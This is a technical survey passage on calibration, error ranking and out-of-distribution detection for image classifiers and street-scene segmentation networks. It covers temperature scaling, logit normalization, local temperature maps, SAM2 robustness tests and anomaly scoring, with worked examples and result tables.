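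### Wrong levels and overlapping scores

A confidence-based detector can fail because the network's confidence is too high or too low overall, or because familiar and unfamiliar inputs receive overlapping confidence values. Adjusting the detection threshold can compensate for the first problem, but when the values overlap, any threshold will misclassify some inputs.

In a hypothetical two-class network, the margins (the winning logit minus the other) roughly follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 8 on familiar pixels and 5 on unfamiliar ones, and a standard deviation of 2 on both. The AUROC is then 0.86. An engineer might set the confidence threshold at 0.90, believing that pixels above it are at least 90% likely to be right. Or the engineer might set it at a quantile, the confidence that only 5% of familiar held-out pixels fall below. The table compares the two choices before and after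 temperature scaling.

| Threshold | Temperature | Familiar pixels flagged | Unfamiliar pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.90 | 1 | 0.2% | 8% |
| Fixed at 0.90 | 3.6 | 48% | 93% |
| 5% quantile (0.991) | 1 | 5% | 44% |
| 5% quantile (0.787) | 3.6 | 5% | 44% |

With a fixed threshold, the level of confidence strongly affects which pixels the detector flags. A quantile threshold moves with the confidences and flags the same pixels at both temperatures, so overconfidence does not harm detection here. But the detector misses 56% of the unfamiliar pixels because their margins lie in the same range as those of many familiar ones. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, it would also have to flag 56% of the familiar ones.

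Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, a doctoral thesis from King's College London, gives a formula for the best detection rate that an overlap allows. Let f(r) and u(r) be the distributions of confidence r on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If both kinds of input are equally common, a rule based on confidence alone can sort at most a share

½(1 + TV), where TV = ½ ∫ |f(r) − u(r)| dr,

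of them correctly. The total variation distance TV is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. In the example it is 0.55, which gives a limit of 77%. Replacing each confidence by an increasing function of itself leaves TV unchanged, so this kind of recalibration cannot raise the limit.

A quantile threshold also depends on familiar classes keeping the confidence they had when the engineer set it. If rain lowers the margins on ordinary road by 2, the detector flags 26% of road pixels instead of 5%, including pixels the network still labels correctly.

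### Calibration without detection

A calibrated network can still fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. The network in the earlier example was calibrated because its constant confidence of 0.896 equaled its average accuracy, but that confidence could not separate its errors from its correct predictions. If its confidence is also 0.896 on every unfamiliar input, its AUROC for detecting them is 0.5.

Good detection does not imply good calibration either. Suppose another network classifies 90% of familiar inputs correctly. Its confidence is 0.9999 for every correct prediction and 0.999 for every wrong prediction and every unfamiliar input. Its ECE is about 0.10, but a threshold between the two confidence values catches all errors and all unfamiliar inputs with no false alarms.

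Engineers usually measure calibration on familiar data, so a network that is perfectly calibrated on city streets could have any confidence on wet clay without changing its measured ECE.

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic version of the constant network. A medical classifier is right in 70% of the cases it calls malignant and 80% of those it calls benign. If an engineer assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every malignant prediction and 0.8 to every benign one, the classifier is well calibrated, but a doctor can no longer tell a doubtful malignant prediction from a clear one.

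A network that makes any mistakes can't have both perfect calibration and perfect error detection. If its confidence perfectly separated correct predictions from wrong ones, the predictions at any given confidence would be all correct or all wrong. Calibration would then require a confidence of 1 for the correct predictions and 0 for the wrong ones. But confidence is the largest of the K class probabilities, so it can't fall below 1/K.

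When a network's confidence ranking is far from perfect, it can be improved without losing calibration. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.99 to half its pixels and 0.81 to the other half, and is right at those rates. It is calibrated and 90% accurate, and its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.75. An equally accurate network that reports 0.90 everywhere is also calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

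### How temperature changes the ranking

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the pixels when there are two classes, but with more classes it can.

Suppose a network with four classes outputs the logits (3, 0, 0, 0) for pixel A and (9, 8, 0, 0) for pixel B. At temperature T = 1, the confidence is 0.87 for A and 0.73 for B. At T = 2, it is 0.60 for A and 0.61 for B. The order switches at about T = 1.87.

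The temperature determines how much each competing class counts. At a low temperature, confidence depends almost entirely on the strongest competitor, and B has one only 1 logit behind the winner. At a high temperature all the competitors count, and confidence approaches

(1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T),

where z_max is the largest logit and z̄ the mean of all K logits. The ranking then depends on how far the winner stands above the mean, which is 2.25 for A and 4.75 for B.

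The better order depends on the task. B's label is doubtful because two known classes have similar scores, but its large logits might still mean that the input is familiar. A higher temperature could therefore make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect but errors harder to detect.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that combines temperature scaling with a small change to the pixels of each image. In one comparison, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%. These results do not separate the effect of temperature scaling from that of the pixel changes.

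Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that a temperature fitted on held-out images slightly worsened the ranking used to detect errors. Even choosing the best temperature with the test labels barely helped. In Cacioli's experiment with cross-entropy, dividing the logits by about 15 also worsened the ranking of errors.

### Rounding

The claim that overconfidence does not affect ranking with two classes holds when confidences are exact. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so different confidences close to 1 can round to the same value.

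In half precision, a 16-bit format, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻¹¹, so a confidence less than 2⁻¹² below 1 rounds to exactly 1. For a large margin m over a single competitor, the distance from 1 is about e⁻ᵐ, so the confidence rounds to 1 when m exceeds 12 ln 2, or about 8.3. In the usual 32-bit format, the distance must be less than 2⁻²⁵, which requires a margin above 25 ln 2, or about 17.3. Confidences saved as an 8-bit image, which has 256 levels, round to the top level at a margin of only about 6.2.

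Two pixels with margins of 9 and 15 then have the same 16-bit confidence, and no threshold can separate them. In the earlier example, with mean margins of 8 and 5, rounding hardly matters. If longer training doubled every margin, the exact and 32-bit confidences would still rank the pixels with an AUROC of 0.86, but the 16-bit confidences would have an AUROC of 0.66.

Recalibrating the rounded values can't restore the lost order, since equal confidences stay equal. The engineer has to divide the logits by the temperature before the softmax, or avoid the softmax and store the log-odds

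ln(p/(1 − p)) = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z_max),

where the sum runs over all classes except the predicted one. For exact numbers, the log-odds rank inputs in the same order as confidence. They do not bunch up near 1, so ordinary precision is enough to keep the order.

### Calibration methods that hurt error detection

Zhu and colleagues found that popular calibration methods often worsen the confidence ranking, although such methods could in principle leave it unchanged. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several methods known to reduce overconfidence, and tested how well confidence separated correct from wrong predictions. One method, mixup, trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended to match. The table shows the results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Its last column gives the share of wrong predictions accepted when the confidence threshold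 is set to accept 95% of correct ones.

| Training | ECE | AUROC for errors | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.041 | 0.908 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 0.030 | 0.869 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | below 0.041 | 0.819 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 0.016 | 0.907 | 45.9% |

Label smoothing lowered the AUROC by 6 to 9 percentage points on all four networks, and mixup lowered it by about 2 to 4. Focal loss had much less effect. The drops were generally smaller on CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

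Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to the way these methods lower confidence on all predictions, including those that warrant high confidence. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but correct and wrong predictions end up in the same range of confidence. The explanation fits the finding by Müller and colleagues that label smoothing erases information about how much an image resembles other classes.

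However, the last column complicates the conclusion that calibration harms error detection. Mixup reduced the share of errors accepted at this threshold on all four CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Its lower AUROC probably comes from worse error detection at stricter thresholds, where the system accepts only its most confident predictions. Mixup could therefore slightly help a robot that needs to accept nearly all correct pixels, but it would be worse for one that acts only on the most confident predictions.

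The ranking can also deteriorate without any calibration method. Zhu and colleagues found that the AUROC for detecting errors fell in the final phase of ordinary training, while test accuracy was still rising. An engineer who keeps the most accurate version of a network may therefore get one whose confidence is a worse guide to its errors. Stopping earlier would preserve the ranking but considerably reduce accuracy.

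### Calibration training and unfamiliar inputs

Zhu and colleagues studied wrong labels within known classes, while Huang tested whether better calibration helps a network detect unfamiliar images. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Huang added a penalty for calibration error to the training loss of an ordinary network and a Bayesian network. The penalty lowered the ECE of the ordinary network by more than 20% and that of the Bayesian network by 50%, but neither became better at detecting the unfamiliar images.

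The penalty uses only familiar training images, so there is no particular reason for it to affect confidence on other images. When Huang also trained the networks to spread their probability evenly over the classes on unlabelled outlier images, detection improved greatly. But this could reduce accuracy and calibration on familiar images, because the networks became underconfident on images that were hard to classify. Huang's final system compensated by giving no answer where it predicted poor calibration. It combined the best calibration and detection only when it rejected about half of the familiar images, which would be a serious drawback for a moving robot.

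The benchmark in *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Ray and Srivastava's method, which classifies images by comparing their features with learned prototypes, had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10, at 0.010, but its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 0.802, below the 0.842 of Monte Carlo dropout. The comparison isn't quite fair, since their method started from features that another network had learned on ImageNet. They also give two incompatible figures for the ECE of dropout, 0.0185 and more than 0.04.

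### Training that improves both

Calibration can improve without making ranking worse. Zhu and colleagues combined sharpness-aware minimization with weight averaging, which takes the mean of the weights from several points late in training. Both techniques favour flat solutions. The researchers reasoned that a correct prediction with a large lead over the other classes survives small changes to the weights, so flat solutions should separate correct from wrong predictions more widely.

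For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, this combination lowered the ECE from 0.041 to 0.005 and raised the AUROC for errors from 0.908 to 0.938. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.847. Here confidence fell mainly for wrong predictions and stayed high for correct ones.

To counter the growth of the logits directly, *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) separates the logit vector f into its length ‖f‖ and its direction. Only the direction determines the predicted class, so logit normalization computes the training loss from f/(τ‖f‖), where τ is a constant. Doubling the clay pixel's logits from (6, 2, 0.5) to (12, 4, 1) then leaves the loss unchanged, and the network can lower it only by improving the direction.

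Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that logit normalization squeezes the features into a few directions, a form of feature collapse. Their variant divides the logits by the average distance between the image's features and the boundaries that separate the predicted class from each of the others. On CIFAR-10, it raised the confidence detector's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.967 for very different images, such as house numbers and textures, and from 0.880 to 0.929 for more similar images. They also report that the variant gives a lower ECE than ordinary training.

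The gains were less even on ImageNet, where Ding and colleagues again used plain confidence as the detector.

| Training | AUROC, similar images | AUROC, very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Logit normalization | 0.746 | 0.915 |
| Extended logit normalization | 0.769 | 0.932 |

The similar images matter more for a robot, and there the original method did worse than cross-entropy and the extended version only slightly better.

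The original method can also produce confidence values too low to be useful. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.678 for it on CIFAR-100, at an accuracy of 70%. This suggests an average confidence of about 0.02, barely above the 0.01 of a uniform guess among 100 classes. A likely reason is that the training loss ignores the length of the logit vector, so the overall level of confidence from a softmax of the raw logits is not meaningful. Fitting a temperature after training could correct the level, and low overall confidence does not by itself prevent detection with a quantile threshold.

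Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tried to improve both calibration and ranking in two stages. They first trained the features so that images of the same class lay close together and images of different classes lay far apart, then fitted a classifier to these features with a calibration method. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images, the ECE fell from 0.217 with ordinary training to 0.138, and their ranking measure rose from 0.940 to 0.962. Accuracy also rose from 48% to 58%, which may account for part of both improvements. When the calibration method was mixup, however, the approach raised the ECE on ordinary CIFAR-100 from 0.055 to 0.270 and lowered accuracy.

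Their ranking figures on ordinary CIFAR-100 are about 0.98, above the 0.83 to 0.88 that Zhu and colleagues measured for error detection on the same images. The two groups used different networks, but the gap is so large that they may also have measured different quantities. The flat-solution results are therefore the clearest evidence that calibration and error detection can improve together.

### Using the other probabilities

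Confidence discards all the class probabilities except the largest. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, use the rest as well. They argue that entropy is no solution, because it is also low when a network is confidently wrong. Their score is

s(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i and dᵢⱼ is a weight for each pair of different classes. They learn the weights from labelled examples of correct and wrong predictions. A pair gets a large weight if the network tends to assign probability to both classes when it is wrong and not when it is right.

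Suppose a network labels two pixels as road with a confidence of 0.98, and assigns the remaining 0.02 to pavement for the first pixel and to sky for the second. Plain confidence and entropy are the same for both. If the network often mistakes pavement for road but never mistakes sky for road, the learned score is higher for the first pixel.

In tests with two architectures, two datasets and five training methods, this score was the best error detector in 11 of 20 comparisons. Its advantage was a smaller share of errors accepted at a fixed threshold, while AUROC was similar for all methods. The score needs hundreds or a few thousand labelled examples, and it reflects the mistakes among them. When feature collapse gives clay and asphalt the same logits, this score can't distinguish them, and neither can any other score computed from the logits, such as the largest logit or the energy.

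### Estimating accuracy on a new route

A builder who cannot detect individual unfamiliar pixels may still be able to tell when accuracy is low over a whole drive. One method uses familiar images to choose a confidence threshold, set so that the share of predictions above it equals the accuracy on those images. For example, if accuracy is 90%, the threshold is set so that 90% of predictions lie above it. If only 75% of predictions lie above that threshold on an unlabelled drive through another city, the estimated accuracy for that drive is 75%. Like a quantile threshold, this method does not require calibrated confidence, but it does require confidence to fall when accuracy falls.

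In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this and nine other ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, which earlier studies had mainly used, but they generally failed on natural shifts such as new camera locations, regions and backgrounds. A robot that moves to a new city meets natural shifts, so a steady average confidence there is weak evidence that its accuracy has not dropped.

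## Segmentation in unfamiliar cities and bad weather

Most of the networks discussed so far assign one label to a whole photograph. A segmentation network makes about two million predictions for a 2048 by 1024 camera image, and these predictions are neither independent nor evenly spread over the classes. As a result, a robot builder can conclude less from a low calibration error in segmentation than in classification.

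### Calibration of a pixel map

If a network mislabels one pixel of wet pavement, it has probably mislabelled the pixels around it too. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) therefore looks for bounds on calibration error that do not assume independent observations. Even a weak dependence greatly reduces the effective size of a test set. If the errors at two pixels of the same image have an average correlation of ρ, the image's n pixels are worth about

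n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With two million pixels and ρ = 0.01, that is only 100. For 250 images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the accuracy is then 0.19 percentage points, not the 0.0013 that the pixel count suggests. More images would reduce it, but more pixels per image would not. de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, found that their calibration figures hardly changed once they sampled 10,000 random pixels per image.

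Confidence also varies systematically within an image. Ding, Han and colleagues (2020) note in *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* that networks usually predict the interior of an object accurately but are less certain near its edge. On an ordinary street, low-confidence pixels therefore mostly follow the outlines of kerbs, cars and people, where uncertainty is usually harmless. If the network labels a whole person as road, its output has no border around them, and its confidence may not drop there.

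Large classes dominate the ECE because it counts every pixel equally. Suppose a network labels a person of 2,000 pixels as road, with a confidence of 0.98, and is perfectly calibrated on the rest of the image. The person adds

(2,000 / 2,097,152) × 0.98 ≈ 0.0009

to the ECE, or less than 0.1 percentage points. The error can even lower the ECE if the rest of the bin is slightly underconfident.

Medical researchers face the same problem because healthy tissue or empty background fills most of a scan. For breast ultrasound, *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.95% over all pixels but 8.1% over the foreground alone, even after the best correction tested.

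Other ways of averaging only partly solve this. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) recommends giving every confidence bin the same weight, so that errors in sparsely filled bins count for more. But the pixels of the person labelled as road are in the fullest bin, along with nearly two million others. With ten equally weighted bins, this mistake would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the average.

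*Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty* (2025) groups pixels by their distance from the true boundary instead, and compares the mean uncertainty with the mean error in each group:

BA-ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ · |uncertaintyᵢ − errorᵢ|,

where the weight wᵢ is larger for groups closer to the boundary. This measure would count the person more heavily, because no part of a narrow figure is far from an edge. It would give little weight to the middle of a wide strip of wet clay. Scoring each class separately is the most direct way to reveal confident errors on people.

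### From European streets to India, fog and night

de Jorge and colleagues tested whether newer segmentation networks are more reliable than older ones when the surroundings change. All the networks had learned from Cityscapes, whose images show European cities by day and mostly in good weather. The researchers tested them on other Cityscapes images and on two datasets with natural shifts. IDD comes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, and ACDC shows streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored only the 19 Cityscapes classes, so the main results concern changed conditions and not unknown objects.

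The older networks used ResNet encoders with 18, 50 or 101 layers. The newer ones were three families of transformers (SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers.

The newer networks kept much more of their accuracy than the ResNets did. A network's relative mIoU error is its mIoU error (100 minus its mIoU) divided by that of the best network on Cityscapes. From Cityscapes to ACDC, this relative error grew about twofold for the newer networks and threefold for the ResNets, while relative calibration error grew about 40-fold for both groups.

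The 40-fold figure compares every network with the one best calibrated on Cityscapes, so most networks' own ECE grew by a smaller factor. The table gives some of the underlying values in percent.

| Network | mIoU: Cityscapes / IDD / ACDC | ECE: Cityscapes / IDD / ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT version) | 76.4 / 57.5 / 47.5 | 0.67 / 5.18 / 19.47 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 / 65.7 / 60.6 | 0.81 / 5.27 / 20.07 |
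| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 / 62.5 / 59.4 | 1.93 / 6.46 / 21.37 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 / 62.0 / 63.2 | 0.83 / 4.14 / 18.59 |

The ECE of these four networks grew between 11-fold and 29-fold. On ACDC, confidence and accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points on average, which is more useful to a robot builder than the ratios.

The ResNet-50 and Segmenter had almost the same mIoU on Cityscapes. In bad weather, Segmenter's mIoU was 16 points higher, but its ECE was only 0.9 points lower. One possible reason is that Segmenter's confidence was also higher, which would offset its higher accuracy. Another is that mIoU weights every class equally, so better labels for rare classes can raise it considerably with little effect on the ECE. The result differs from what Minderer and colleagues found for whole-image classifiers, where the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated.

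Changes to training made little difference to calibration on ACDC. Pretraining ConvNeXt-B on a larger version of ImageNet raised its ECE on ACDC from 19.0% to 20.1%. Halving SegFormer-B5's training time lowered its ECE on Cityscapes from 1.93% to 1.07%, as one would expect if long training inflates confidence, but its ECE on ACDC stayed at 21%.

Even these figures may understate the overconfidence on small classes. In *DA-Cal*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) computed a class-balanced ECE for a network trained on Cityscapes with the same kind of encoder as SegFormer-B5. They measured 6.3% on Cityscapes and 32.7% on ACDC, both far above SegFormer-B5's 1.9% and 21.4%, though the comparison is rough because the decoders and training differed.

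A single temperature fitted on Cityscapes improved calibration for all the networks that de Jorge and colleagues tested. SegFormer benefited most because it was the worst calibrated on familiar images. The relative gains on IDD and ACDC were marginal. Fitting the temperature on labelled ACDC images worked much better but still left an ECE of several percent, perhaps because no single temperature suits fog, snow and night.

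### Ranking errors and flagging unfamiliar images

de Jorge and colleagues measured misclassification detection with the prediction rejection ratio. To compute it, they rejected pixels in order of confidence, lowest first, and tracked the accuracy of the rest. They scaled the result so that a random order scores 0% and an order that rejects every error first scores 100%.

The scores were roughly 40% to 60% on Cityscapes and 25% to 35% on ACDC. Confidence was therefore a worse guide to errors in bad weather, where errors were most common. The ResNets ranked errors better on Cityscapes, but the newer networks ranked them better on ACDC, so a builder who compares networks only in good weather could choose the wrong one.

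For OOD detection, the researchers averaged the confidence of all pixels in an image and tested whether this average was lower for IDD and ACDC than for Cityscapes. The AUROC ranged from about 0.4, which is worse than chance, to nearly 1.0. The small ResNet-18 was the best detector, and networks with a higher mIoU tended to be worse detectors.

Part of this trade-off arises because the test counts every image from Bangalore as unfamiliar, even if the network labels the street correctly. A network that is accurate in the new city therefore scores worse for being confident there. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on ACDC the networks' confidence was about 20 points too high. A builder could run a ResNet-18 alongside a more accurate network, purely as a detector, though de Jorge and colleagues did not try this.

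The average confidence over an image also gives almost no information about a single object. If the confidence on a person covering 2,000 pixels drops from 0.98 to 0.30, the image average falls by 0.0006. In a separate test on pixels of classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as autorickshaws and billboards, the AUROC was between about 0.7 and 0.8.

A network can be among the best at one of these tasks and among the worst at another. Mask2Former, which predicts a set of object masks with class probabilities and combines them into pixel probabilities, had the highest mIoU on all three datasets. It was also the best at finding pixels of unknown classes and at ranking errors on Cityscapes. But it ranked errors much worse than other networks on ACDC, and it was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes.

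### A temperature for every pixel

If object interiors, boundaries and background all need different corrections, one temperature can't suit the whole image. Local temperature scaling, which Ding, Han and colleagues proposed, replaces the single temperature by a map. The confidence at pixel x becomes

max over classes k of softmax(z(x) / T(x))ₖ,

where z(x) are the logits and T(x) is the temperature at that pixel. A small convolutional network receives the image and the logits and outputs the map. Engineers train it with the usual log loss on labelled held-out images and leave the segmentation network unchanged.

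The map, like a single temperature, leaves the predicted labels unchanged, but some corrections change them. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) gives a Cityscapes example in which a more flexible correction changed labels mainly along the borders between classes, where the logits are close together. Such changes could shift where a delivery robot places the edge of the pavement.

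In an experiment on brain scans, Ding, Han and colleagues showed why local corrections matter. A single temperature calibrated confidence almost as well as a map of local temperatures over a whole image, but only the map calibrated it well within small patches. The single temperature left errors in individual patches that largely cancelled when averaged over the image.

de Jorge and colleagues first tried a simpler method between these two. It groups the held-out images by their features, fits one temperature per group, and gives each new image the temperature of the nearest group. With only Cityscapes images to form the groups, this barely improved calibration on IDD and ACDC, since no group resembled a snowy street. It worked well once the held-out set included labelled images from those datasets.

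The researchers also proved that better calibration within every group does not guarantee better calibration overall. Suppose two groups of equal size fall in the same confidence bin, one underconfident by 10 points and the other overconfident by 10. Their errors cancel, so the combined ECE is zero. A correction that leaves both groups overconfident by 5 points improves each of them but raises the combined ECE to 5 points. A developer who pools sunny and rainy drives could therefore reject a correction that improves calibration in both.

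Local temperature scaling was clearly the best of the three methods on unfamiliar images, even when the small network was trained only on Cityscapes. For some segmentation networks on ACDC, it gave a lower ECE than a single temperature fitted on ACDC itself. On Cityscapes, the single temperature worked best.

The method also greatly improved the ranking of errors on ACDC and somewhat improved the detection of unfamiliar images, while a single temperature did little for either. Suppose there are two classes, and the winning logit leads by 6 on both a sunny road and a snowy one. A single temperature of 2 gives a confidence of 0.95 on both. If the small network instead predicts a temperature of 2 for the sunny road and 4 for the snowy one, the confidence is 0.95 on the first and 0.82 on the second. The predicted temperature therefore adds information about unfamiliarity that the logits lack.

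The same effect explains why grouping the images improved detection even though the groups' temperatures were too inaccurate to improve calibration much. Unfamiliar images tended to fall into groups with higher temperatures, which lowered the model's confidence on them relative to familiar images.

Some of the signal comes from the camera image itself. De Jorge and colleagues trained versions of the small network that received only the logits or only the image. The logits alone worked best on Cityscapes for most segmentation networks. On ACDC, the image alone worked better than the logits alone, though results varied. The ACDC result would make sense if the segmentation network's features lose information about snow or darkness that is still present in the pixels.

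However, the small network was not trained on snow, so it won't necessarily predict a high temperature for it. Li, Sun and colleagues warn that local temperatures fitted in one setting often transfer poorly to another, and their own results show a smaller benefit. They tested networks that had already adapted to ACDC by training on its unlabelled images. For one of these networks, the class-balanced ECE on ACDC was 22.8% without correction. Temperatures fitted on Cityscapes reduced it to 20.2% with a single temperature and 19.3% with local temperatures, while an ensemble reached 17.7%.

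Their own method, DA-Cal, reached 12.2% by training the temperature network on unlabelled ACDC images as well. The temperature network adjusts the confidence of the segmentation network's predictions on these images, and the segmentation network learns from the adjusted predictions. A temporary copy of part of the segmentation network also takes one training step on them. The temperature network learns the adjustments that make this copy perform best on images pasted together from both datasets. A robot company could apply this to recordings from a new city without labelling them, but only after its vehicles have driven there.

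### A SAM2 network in rain and fog

Developers now often start from a foundation model such as Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on more than a billion object masks. Landgraf and colleagues took the image encoder of its successor, SAM2, added a decoder and trained the result on Cityscapes. They tested it on ordinary Cityscapes images and on versions with heavy artificial rain or fog.

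Even with a better encoder, the plain network's mIoU fell from 76.6% on the ordinary images to 46.7% in rain and 54.0% in fog. Its ECE rose from 0.95% to 5.09% in rain and 3.09% in fog.

The researchers then compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: Monte Carlo dropout, a sub-ensemble of ten decoders, evidential learning, and test-time augmentation, which runs the network on flipped and rescaled copies of the image and averages the results. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong pixels whose uncertainty is above the median for their image. For a random score, this share would be 50%.

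| Method | Time per image | ECE: clear / rain / fog | Errors caught: clear / rain / fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 59 ms | 0.95% / 5.09% / 3.09% | 76% / 81% / 80% |
| Test-time augmentation | 203 ms | 1.76% / 0.84% / 7.46% | 81% / 84% / 77% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 656 ms | 1.30% / 5.33% / 5.67% | 80% / 78% / 81% |
| Sub-ensemble | 315 ms | 0.65% / 7.07% / 4.82% | 92% / 83% / 89% |
| Evidential learning | 73 ms | 4.97% / 12.24% / 14.26% | 51% / 75% / 67% |

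No method was the best calibrated in every setting. Test-time augmentation had by far the lowest ECE in rain, but in fog its ECE was more than twice that of the plain network. A developer who tested only in rain would have picked it and made calibration in fog worse. ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, so averaging predictions over the augmented images may have lowered confidence too far in fog. One augmentation turned the image upside down, which puts the sky below the road and can exaggerate uncertainty.

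The sub-ensemble was the best at catching errors in clear weather and fog, but it had a higher ECE than the plain network in rain and fog. Ovadia and colleagues had found ensembles to be the best calibrated classifiers on altered images, but their ensembles consisted of complete networks, while the sub-ensemble's ten decoders share one encoder.

The plain network also shows that confidence can become less well calibrated without getting worse at ranking correct predictions above errors. In rain its ECE was five times as high as in clear weather, but a slightly larger share of its errors fell in the half of each image treated as uncertain. This measure is generous, though, because a robot that avoided half of what its camera saw could hardly drive.

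The ECE of 5% in artificial rain is hard to compare with the 20% that de Jorge and colleagues found on ACDC, because the networks differ and artificial rain leaves the streets, buildings and daylight of Cityscapes in place. The mIoU fell about as much in the rain as the ResNet-50's did on ACDC. The network may have failed mainly on classes that cover few pixels, which would greatly reduce mIoU but have little effect on ECE.

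### Confidence in other foundation models

Using SAM directly creates a further problem because the model outlines an object that a user points to and gives the whole mask only one score, an estimate of its intersection over union with the true object. Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* that this hides unreliable pixels. For example, if a road mask of 100,000 pixels wrongly includes a person of 2,000 pixels and is otherwise perfect, its true intersection over union is 0.98. SAM could estimate this score correctly without indicating that the mask includes a person.

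Zhou and colleagues replaced SAM2's mask decoder with a Bayesian one that outputs an uncertainty for every pixel, but this uncertainty matched the model's errors less well on new kinds of images. They therefore trained two more networks to make the training images harder, one by changing each object's colours and the other by slightly bending its shape. SAM2 learns to segment both the original and the altered images. After training on one video dataset, the model segmented images from 23 other datasets more accurately, and its uncertainty matched its errors better. The model separates an object from its background but does not name it, so a robot would still need a classifier to tell road from pavement.

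Larger comparisons also show no clear winner. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) tested 39 ways of producing predictions with Mask2Former and three encoders, training on Cityscapes and testing on VIPER, a set of simulated driving images, and vice versa. Error detection and calibration became much worse under both shifts, whatever the method. Compared with the plain network, the more elaborate methods ranged from a 100% loss in one calibration test to double-digit percentage gains in detecting images with an added unknown object.

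One of the three encoders was DINOv2, a foundation model. Models based on it had ranked highly in an earlier competition on reliable segmentation, but Smith and Ferrie saw no such advantage under shift. They had trouble training it, so this is weak evidence against foundation models. They also tested using earlier video frames as extra predictions, which worked very well for detecting added objects. But these objects were easy to spot because they were missing from the earlier frames, whereas a mattress that has been in view for two seconds would appear in them.

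Pretraining on images close to the intended use does not guarantee good calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 encoders on satellite and aerial images with artificial cloud and other damage. Some were specialized encoders, pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and others were general encoders, pretrained on ordinary photographs. On the two classification datasets where every encoder received the same colour channels, both groups had an ECE of about 2% on clean images. Under moderately heavy cloud, the ECE was 44% for the specialized encoders and 25% for the general ones.

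The specialized encoders' features changed less as the cloud thickened but lost just as much of the information needed to classify the image, which resembles feature collapse. Temperature scaling and ensembles could not restore the lost calibration. A Gaussian process on top of the features roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Lehmann and colleagues also let the classifiers abstain when their confidence was low, much as a robot might stop when its network's confidence drops. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15%, but the classifiers still gave an answer almost every time.

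## Finding objects that belong to no known class

Fog, cloud and darkness do not introduce new classes of object, but a mattress on the road belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. To detect it, the robot needs to give every pixel an anomaly score, which should be high on the mattress and low on everything the network has learned to recognize. The network's confidence is often lowest on pixels that contain no anomaly, so using low confidence as the score, though the obvious choice, can mislead the robot.

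### Confident objects and uncertain edges

The road logit falls from one pixel to the next across a kerb, while the pavement logit rises. Each class gets about half the probability where the two logits cross, so a thin line of low confidence follows the kerb even on the most familiar street. An unknown object need not produce low confidence. A grey crate, for example, may have the flat, even texture of asphalt and share little with cars, people or any other class. The road logit is then far higher than the others over the whole side of the crate, and the softmax turns that margin into high confidence.

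*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) measured the overlap in uncertainty between road and obstacle pixels for a network trained on Cityscapes. It used entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all classes are equally probable. On Lost and Found, a set of photographs of small obstacles on German roads, the median entropy was 0.02 for road pixels and 0.29 for obstacle pixels. But a tenth of the obstacle pixels had an entropy of 0.04 or less, while a quarter of the road pixels had an entropy above 0.04.

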